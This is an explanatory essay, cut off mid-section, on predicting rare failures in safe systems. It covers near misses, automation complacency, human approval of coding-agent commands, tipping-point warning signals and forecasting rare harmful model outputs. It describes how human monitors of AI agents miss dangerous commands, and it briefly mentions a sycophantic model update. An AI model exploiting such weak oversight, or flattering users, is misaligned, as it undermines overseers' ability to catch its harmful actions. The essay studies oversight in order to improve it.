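René Amalberti, a French expert on aviation safety, argued in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001) that incident reports become less useful as a system becomes safer. He was writing about systems such as commercial aviation, which have fewer than about one disaster per million operations. In his view, their remaining accidents come from combinations of small problems, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone. Because each problem looks harmless, reports of it are little help in predicting the next disaster.

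The number of possible combinations supports his argument. If an airline records 100 kinds of minor problem, they can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations may never have occurred, and counting each problem separately doesn't show which combinations are dangerous.

Barnett and Wang's results are consistent with Amalberti's claim, but the claim is hard to test because fatal accidents are so rare. From 1987 to 1996, the airlines with national networks had 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights, or about one in three million. With so few accidents, even a useful indicator might show no measurable relationship with them, so we can't tell from these data whether the indicators lost predictive power or whether it became too hard to measure.

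Reports may also seem to lose predictive power because people act on them. Suppose a system has 100 possible causes of disaster, and 80 of them produce near misses first. If engineers use the reports to fix 75 of those 80, only 25 causes remain, and 20 of them give no warning. The share that gives warning has fallen from 80% to 20% only because the reports were useful. An airline that stopped collecting reports would risk letting the 75 fixed causes return.

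Some disasters in very safe systems have a clear precursor. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The same problem had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but the crew regained control and landed. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's written report left out important symptoms, and the aircraft returned to service.

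Amalberti is probably right that the total number of incidents is of little use for predicting the next disaster in such a system. But if he means that individual reports are of little use too, he overstates the case, because anyone who had read a full account of that earlier flight would have had good reason to ground the aircraft.

### When a near miss looks like a success

People can see a precursor and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one of a series of experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission, who made the same questionable decisions in every version. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third a design flaw caused a problem that did no damage only because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way. Participants judged the manager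 who had the near miss about as favourably as the one whose mission succeeded, and far more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

Another experiment tested whether near misses change people's own decisions. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. All received the same estimate of the chance that the storm would disable the rover, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. This group was more willing to drive. They did not dispute the estimate, but the risk apparently felt smaller to them.

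This is a mistake when the probability is known. If each storm has a 40% chance of disabling the rover, the rover will survive three storms 22% of the time, and the fourth will be just as dangerous. In real operations, people rarely know the probability, so each safe passage is some evidence that the risk is lower than they feared. The experiments therefore show that people can take too much comfort from near misses, but not that taking any comfort is always unreasonable. They also tested decisions with no real consequences, though the effect appeared among NASA staff as well as students.

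The way people describe a near miss affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. They took more risk when earlier events looked like disasters that had not happened, and less when the events looked like disasters that had almost happened. Someone whose house came through a hurricane untouched may feel safer, but the same person may take precautions if a tree just missed the house. Near misses may therefore have been a source of the *normalisation of deviance* that preceded the *Challenger* accident, since each damaged O-ring that held could look like proof that the joint worked.

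Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same pattern in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as size or carefulness. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, after those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not have fewer accidents after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

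The study supports only part of what the experiments suggest, because it found that airlines failed to learn from the less obvious near misses but did not establish that those near misses made them more reckless. Airlines did improve after obvious near misses, which helps explain why near misses can be poor predictors. If an airline responds to an engine fire by fixing its engines, fewer accidents will follow, and a simple correlation will make fires look harmless or even beneficial.

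Operators can make hidden near misses easier to spot by recording both the actual harm and what would have happened if luck or the last safeguard had failed. For the shutdown command that OpenAI rated as low severity, such a record might have led engineers to ask why only a time limit had stopped it.

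## Do people watch less closely when a system rarely fails?

The last safeguard is often a person meant to watch a system and step in when it fails, and a long run without failures may make that person less attentive. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Experiments show that people are often more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare or a machine performs steadily, but it is harder to show that they are checking less than they should.

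### Monitoring a steady machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

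The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and some participants in the constant condition had a routine that consistently performed poorly. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of constant reliability rather than of rare failures. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, which suggests that competing work matters as much as the machine's behaviour.

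May and colleagues (1993) varied reliability and found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand. Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007) is more relevant to rare failures. It reports two studies of reliability, task complexity, trust and experience. Participants who trusted the system more monitored it less well. Trust may have made them less attentive, but people who miss a system's failures will also find it more trustworthy. Bailey concluded in his dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), that with highly reliable systems, complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states.

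### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have measured the effect of rarity more precisely in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Misses still fell from about 35 per 1,000 images to three, but they would have fallen to less than one had the miss rate stayed at 7%.

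In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Even when people could correct themselves, misses rose from 4% to 10% when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity does not raise the miss rate under these conditions is too strong, because a study with ten people in each group could easily fail to distinguish a real increase of that size from chance. But the corrections show that many misses were slips by people who had seen the tool and pressed the wrong key.

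The evidence from professionals is mixed. Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of rarity on how accurately radiologists detected disease. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce.

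People may be much more likely to miss the rarest targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a game whose players act as airport screeners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so the gap may partly reflect unfamiliarity. A reviewer who has never seen an agent try to delete a database would also lack practice at spotting it.

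### Why people miss what is rare

Reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. A reviewer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should flag an image only if it is more likely than not to contain a target. When half of the images contain one, weak evidence is enough. When one in 100 does, the reviewer needs evidence that is 99 times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without. This stricter threshold leads to more misses but fewer false alarms. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% of tool-free images to 0.06% as tools became rarer. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of targets, and weak evidence should be enough again.

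Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes evidence that when targets are rare, searchers give up sooner as well as becoming more reluctant to report a target. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people responded 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a detection. Slowing people down may not help, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms.

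A third possible cause is that people with several tasks have good reason to neglect the one that rarely needs them. This would explain why Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when people had nothing else to do. If this is the cause, people would also watch more closely when more is at stake, which researchers can test by offering bonuses.

### Reviewing the output of AI

In most experiments on people who review AI output, errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings they checked contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They missed 45% of even the largest errors. Because reviewers can miss many errors even when errors are common, a low detection rate is not proof that people have become less attentive because failures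 are rare.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, those with the worse AI also spent more time and effort on the résumés. In visual search, rarer targets still led to fewer misses overall, but in this experiment the loss of human effort outweighed the improvement in the AI.

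Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of an AI system's early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how well people reviewed its later ones, and neither did a bonus payment. The strongest predictor of how well people reviewed was their existing attitude to AI, with sceptics catching errors more reliably. Reviewers also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value. These results count against the idea that a few good answers are enough to make reviewers less careful, and the bonus's lack of effect counts against a purely rational explanation of careless reviewing. The results don't show what happens after months of good answers.

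### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that this is happening, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a plan gives them more reasons to object than a single command does.

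Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own to protect, so people may be more careful in real work. The decline during a session could reflect tiredness, growing trust or the fact that testers who click quickly see more requests. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most requests with an automated classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands it let through, so human approval would have added very little as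 a second check.

Many users have turned off approval for at least some actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users have used that mode or turned off Claude Code's permission requests for shell commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a third-party summary, puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

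Trust growing with experience is one possible explanation for this, but there are others. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study, acknowledges that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every step to supervising the whole task, which could be better or worse. The interruption rate does not show how many harmful actions people stopped in time.

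Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They found that 64% said they often approve at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Careful code review therefore offers little assurance about an agent's actions, which may leave no trace in the code.

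Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the agents' requests. The developers reported their own habits at a single point in time, so these results can't show that a record of few failures caused those habits.

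### Justified trust and complacency

Checking takes time, and a more reliable system needs less checking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can't call people complacent just because they missed a failure. Researchers have to compare how often people checked the system with how often they should have checked it.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long it is worth checking a draft for errors. In his model, the chance that a reviewer has not yet found an existing error falls exponentially with checking time. Let *κ* be the average time needed to find an error, *R* the time needed to repair it, and *c* the loss if it gets through, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error, *q*, exceeds *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*), and the best checking time is then *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†). With Lijo's example values of 5, 10 and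 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

A reviewer who misses 85% of errors may therefore be making the best use of their time. As long as checking is still worthwhile, a better AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. The exact figures depend on the assumed exponential curve, and Lijo's experiment tested AI reviewers rather than people.

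The case for checking less is much weaker when failures are serious. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, the best checking time at an error rate of 1% rises from 50 seconds to 24 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than one draft in 12,000 contains an error. By the rule of three, an operator would need to check about 36,000 drafts fully and find no errors to be confident of that. A few hundred good results may be enough to justify trust when the likely errors are typos, but too few when an error could delete a database.

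Trusting an AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, if the AI makes errors often enough, a reviewer who believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate saves about 12 minutes on each draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times the true rate loses about seven minutes.

### When failures fall and misses rise

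Suppose an AI service handles 100,000 tasks a month and fails on 1,000 of them, and reviewers miss 10% of the failures. An update then makes failures ten times rarer, but the reviewers relax and miss 50% of them.

| | Before the update | After the update, same usage | After the update, ten times the usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
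| Share that reviewers miss | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Failures that reviewers catch | 900 | 50 | 500 |
| Undetected failures | 100 | 50 | 500 |

At the same usage, the system fails a tenth as often after the update, but undetected failures only halve, from 100 to 50. The service is still safer than before. If reviewers stopped checking altogether, there would be 100 undetected failures, the same number as before the update, and the operator would save the whole cost of review. This is the best argument for checking less, but it assumes that the remaining failures are no more harmful than the old ones.

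If usage also grows tenfold, undetected failures rise fivefold, from 100 to 500. Each task is still half as likely as before to end in an undetected failure, so individual users are better off, but total harm has grown. The operator's record contains only the failures that reviewers caught, so it is misleading whether or not usage grows. At constant usage, recorded failures fall eighteenfold, which exaggerates the improvement. With ten times the usage, they fall by 44% even though undetected failures rise. To estimate undetected failures, the operator has to re-examine a random sample of the tasks that reviewers approved, or plant known faults and count how many the reviewers miss.

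## Can changes in a metric's fluctuations warn of a breakdown?

Most of the warning signs discussed so far help only if someone knows what kind of failure to expect, such as leaks at a refinery or retries at an overloaded server. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues described signs that might work without that knowledge. Many systems, from lakes to the human brain, have a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which they shift abruptly to a different state. As they approach it, their average condition may hardly change, but their fluctuations around that average often do.

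### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A stable system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance. As the system approaches a tipping point, the pull back toward that state weakens, reaching zero at the threshold, so recovery takes longer. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*. New disturbances arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so fluctuations grow larger and each state resembles the previous one more closely.

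The simplest model of this is *x*(*t*+1) = *φx*(*t*) + noise, where *x* is the system's distance from normal and the noise has variance *σ*². The number *φ* is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. It is also the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive values. If the variance of *x* has settled at *V*, then *V* = *φ*²*V* + *σ*², so *V* = *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²).

| *φ* | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance of the fluctuations |
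|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3*σ*² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3*σ*² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50*σ*² |

When *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the typical fluctuation doubles in size even though the disturbances are no larger. In the formula, larger disturbances also raise the variance. If they double in size while recovery stays the same, the variance quadruples but the autocorrelation doesn't change. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of slowing down than a rise in variance alone.

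### How analysts look for it

An analyst first removes the trend from the data, usually by subtracting a smoothed version of the series, because a steady rise would otherwise look like strong autocorrelation. The analyst then slides a window, often half the length of the series, along the data and calculates the variance and autocorrelation of the values inside it. Short windows give imprecise estimates. With 50 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.24, so a rise to 0.6 could not be distinguished from sampling error. A longer window gives more precise estimates but leaves less of the series over which to see them change.

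Analysts generally use *Kendall's τ* to measure whether the estimates are rising. It is the share of all pairs of estimates in which the later one is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. It equals 1 when the estimates rise steadily and is about 0 when they have no trend.

The standard significance test for *τ* is misleading here because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so their estimates are correlated. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows a simulated stable system whose autocorrelation rose by chance with a *τ* of 0.7. A better test is to generate many artificial series that resemble the data but approach no tipping point, and count how often they produce a *τ* at least as high as the real one.

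You can't tell from a rise in fluctuations, even a genuine one, when the system will tip. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, argue that a warning without a deadline can't be tested, and describe how to extrapolate one. In the most common kind of tipping point, a stable state disappears as the pressure on the system grows. If the pressure grows steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly near the threshold. Suppose the recovery rate drops from 0.4 to 0.3 per day over seven months. Its square drops from 0.16 to 0.09, or 0.01 a month, so it should reach zero in nine more months. Extrapolating the rate itself would give 21 months. Either forecast is wrong if the pressure eases or accelerates, or if the system is still too far from the threshold for the linear trend to apply.

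### Tests in nature and in simulations

Early evidence was encouraging but had no comparison group, since researchers had chosen the records because a transition followed. Scheffer and colleagues report that autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate, and that the variance of a patient's brain signals rose minutes before an epileptic seizure.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment on two neighbouring lakes. Ecologists gradually added predatory fish to one lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored the other for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But the change was already under way when they appeared, so the warning would have been less useful to anyone hoping to prevent it.

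Boettiger and Hastings estimated the error rates of two methods for detecting an approaching tipping point, using three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice core from before a glaciation. To each record they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then simulated 500 series from each model. They checked how well each method distinguished the two sets of series. The first method was based on rising variance, and the second on which model made the data more likely.

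| Record | Observations | Collapses caught by rising variance, at 5% false alarms | Collapses caught by comparing models, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from rising variance, if it catches 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% |

On the two real records, rising variance was practically useless, because raising alarms at random in 5% of cases would also catch 5% of collapses. Comparing models did much better, but the simulated series came from the same two models being compared, and real data would probably not fit either model as well.

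In a companion article, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), the same researchers simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point. They selected 266 that had collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these showed rising variance and autocorrelation more often than unselected populations from the same simulation. A population can collapse by chance only through a rapid run of losses, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Tests of the method on past collapses will therefore overestimate how well it works, because it will appear to have predicted some collapses that happened by chance.

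Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, avoided this problem by comparing five honeybee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated colonies that survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each indicator on the same scale as the warnings of banking crises described earlier, where 50% is no better than guessing.

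| Indicator | Score with daily averages | Score with 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

With only five hives in each group, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 19 points, so none of these results is reliably different from guessing. The team's simulations are more informative. The simulated colonies slow down before collapse, as the theory predicts, but a year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled it. In a simulated record of more than 27 years, the signal became detectable only after about 1,600 days, so a system can collapse long before its slowing is measurable.

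### Low variance before banking crises, rising variance before crashes

Financial markets have much longer records. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They calculated autocorrelation and variance in 500-day windows and measured the trend in each over the final year before a crash. Autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all, but variance rose strongly before all four crashes. They concluded that the markets were probably not approaching a tipping point, and that disturbances grew until they were large enough to cause a crash.

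Over 115 years of data, they found 16 periods with a very strong rise (a *τ* above 0.9). Nine preceded a crisis and seven were false alarms. This count is lenient, because the nine include a signal that began more than three years before the 1929 crash and one that preceded a crisis in Israel in 1983. By the dates in their list, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years.

Guttal and colleagues also seem to have measured variance in index points. If an index doubles while its daily percentage changes stay the same, its variance in points quadruples. Some of the signals may therefore reflect a rising market rather than a more turbulent one. This would help explain why volatility, which uses percentage changes, did not rise consistently in either the Dow Jones or the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash.

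The finding does not necessarily contradict the long-run study by Danielsson and colleagues, in which unusually low volatility preceded banking crises, because the two studies covered different periods and because volatility can be rising and still be low. Danielsson and colleagues averaged volatility over five years and left out at least the last six months before the crisis year, while Guttal and colleagues looked for a change within the final year.

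Suppose a country's volatility is normally 16% a year. It stays at 10% for four years while banks and investors borrow more, then climbs to 14% in the fifth year as heavily indebted investors react more strongly to bad news. Both studies' warning signs would be present, because volatility was far below normal over the five years and rose during the last one. An alarm that responded only to large fluctuations would miss the slow build-up of debt. If it responded only to small ones, it might switch off just as the crisis approached.

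This sequence is plausible, but neither study tested it. One examined banking crises and the other stock-market crashes, and many crashes don't lead to a banking crisis. Scheffer and colleagues had already noted that volatility rises before some market upheavals and falls before others.

### Machine-learning detectors and power grids

Several teams have trained neural networks on simulated tipping points, hoping the networks would learn patterns that variance and autocorrelation don't capture. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's own detector, TipPFN, with older methods on 15 sets of simulated and real data. The scores mean the same as those for the beehives.

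| Method | All 15 sets | Epileptic seizures | Extinction of water fleas | Laboratory oscillations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 57% | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| An older neural network (Bury and colleagues, 2021) | 61% | 67% | 48% | 48% |
| TipPFN, no examples | 68% | 67% | 53% | 52% |
| TipPFN, two examples | 86% | 82% | 83% | 52% |

TipPFN's advantage depends heavily on its examples, which are other series recorded from the same system, some containing a transition. If a failure has never happened, no recording of such a transition exists, although simulated examples sometimes worked as well. TipPFN's developers also ran this comparison themselves.

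A detector that scores 86% still makes many errors. If its outputs for transitions and for harmless series follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of transitions would also flag about 40% of harmless series. A threshold that flags only 5% of harmless series would catch about 45% of transitions. Rising variance scored 57%, so under the same assumption, using it to catch 90% of transitions would mean flagging about 85% of harmless series.

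Du Plessis and colleagues warn that neural-network detectors are still prone to false alarms on data unlike their training data. They can also miss transitions. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) describes a network that looks for *flickering*, in which a system jumps briefly into another state and back before it shifts for good. The network gave a warning in three real records but not in two others, where the fluctuations before the transition were weaker.

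There is little evidence from power grids. Sevinchan and colleagues report that TipPFN signalled hidden instability two minutes before a blackout became apparent. That might be enough time for automatic equipment to act, but a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from a single event. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) uses signs of slowing down to decide when to trust a classifier's output, so it doesn't test whether those signs give early warning.

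### Failures that give no such warning

Du Plessis and colleagues set out four conditions that the method depends on. The system must move slowly through a threshold at which its stable state becomes unstable. The disturbances must be small and fairly simple. The method also needs enough good data, collected often enough. The pressure on the system must change slowly and in a consistent direction.

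A sudden shock breaks the first condition, because it can cause a system to fail even if its recovery has not slowed. A system can also fail because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even if it would have stayed stable under a slower change. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a study of Atlantic ocean currents, describes variance and autocorrelation as ineffective in both situations.

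Hidden software faults are harder to predict this way, because there may be nothing that slows down. A program that mishandles one unusual input works normally until that input arrives. For example, the Cruise car's rule for pulling over after a collision was the same the day before the car dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI's sycophantic update and the traffic change that worsened Anthropic's routing error both took effect abruptly. None of these systems drifted towards a threshold.

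An operator who applied the procedure to AI metrics would also get false signals because of how the metrics are calculated. If users' conversations are flagged independently at a constant rate, the variance of the weekly count equals its average, so doubling the traffic doubles the variance even if the system is just as stable. Many dashboards show seven-day averages, which have an autocorrelation of 0.86 from one day to the next even when the daily values are independent. The analyst therefore needs unsmoothed rates rather than counts or moving averages.

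### Applications to AI and computing services

Work on computing services comes closest to using slowing down in practice. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models servers that can get stuck in an overloaded state after a brief fault. The calculated recovery time rises rapidly as a server's settings approach those that make it vulnerable. But this result comes from a model with known settings, and detecting the same slowing in a live service's metrics is a different task.

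Scheffer and colleagues suggest measuring recovery directly, by disturbing a system slightly and timing its return to normal. This is impractical for most ecosystems but easy for software, where an engineer can send a short burst of extra requests. However, a small burst can fail to reveal the risk of a breakdown.

In the earlier example of a server that handles 1,000 requests a second, retries can prevent recovery once the load exceeds 500. The time to recover from a small disturbance barely changes as the load crosses that threshold. A burst of 100 extra requests clears in 0.18 seconds at a load of 450 and in 0.22 seconds at 550, too quickly for anyone to wait the two seconds that trigger a retry. To reveal the problem, the engineer would have to create a backlog of about 2,000 requests, enough to trigger the retries, and that test could bring the service down.

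The arguments about AI models are more theoretical. Researchers have found that language models lose variety in their output when developers repeatedly train them on model-generated text. *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a preprint, presents a mathematical theory of such losses and argues that, in one broad class of models, the collapse is abrupt and shows no slowing down beforehand. That may be true within the theory, but the preprint bases it on the general claim that abrupt transitions show no slowing down. This claim conflicts with the standard account, in which a system can slow down before its stable state abruptly disappears.

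*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) evaluates alarms that monitor a language model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). An alarm that fires after an answer has started to go wrong may help to stop that answer, but it comes too late to warn of the failure. Such alarms also cover seconds within one answer, whereas an operator watching for growing fragility needs to compare measurements across weeks or months.

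None of this work tests whether the fluctuations of an operator's metrics grow before a deployed AI system fails. The most promising place to test this would be a part of the operation under steadily growing pressure, such as the human review of flagged conversations. If reviewers can handle 1,000 cases a day and 900 arrive, they need five days to clear a backlog of 500. If 980 arrive, they need 25 days. The time to recover from each busy period would show how close the team was to falling permanently behind, even if nobody knew its exact capacity. But an operator who knows the capacity can just compare it with the number of new cases, which takes much less data and no estimate of variance or autocorrelation.

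## Can rare failures be forecast from tests and ordinary use?

A developer can try to estimate the probability of a rare failure before release. The main difficulty is that tests are much smaller than deployments. If a model misbehaves on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a million user queries have a 63% chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure, assuming that failures are independent. By this calculation, a service with 10 million queries a day would average ten such failures a day. But by the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure only rule out probabilities above three in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

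### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test query that gets a harmless answer can still provide information about failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two models may both show no failures in testing, but if the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 1% for one and one in a billion for the other, the first is much closer to failing.

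Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.93 for one in 1,000, and 0.37 for one half. They take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high as each one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the score of the riskiest of *n* queries.

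Suppose the elicitation probability *p* is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log *p* by a third.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
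| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |

The table shows what Jones and colleagues call the *worst-query risk*. The same line gives the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Their last measure, the *aggregate risk*, is the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour if the model answers each once. It can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

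To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

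If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

Jones and colleagues also simplified the problem by mostly measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling thousands of answers. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key word, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

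### When the test lacks the most dangerous kind of query

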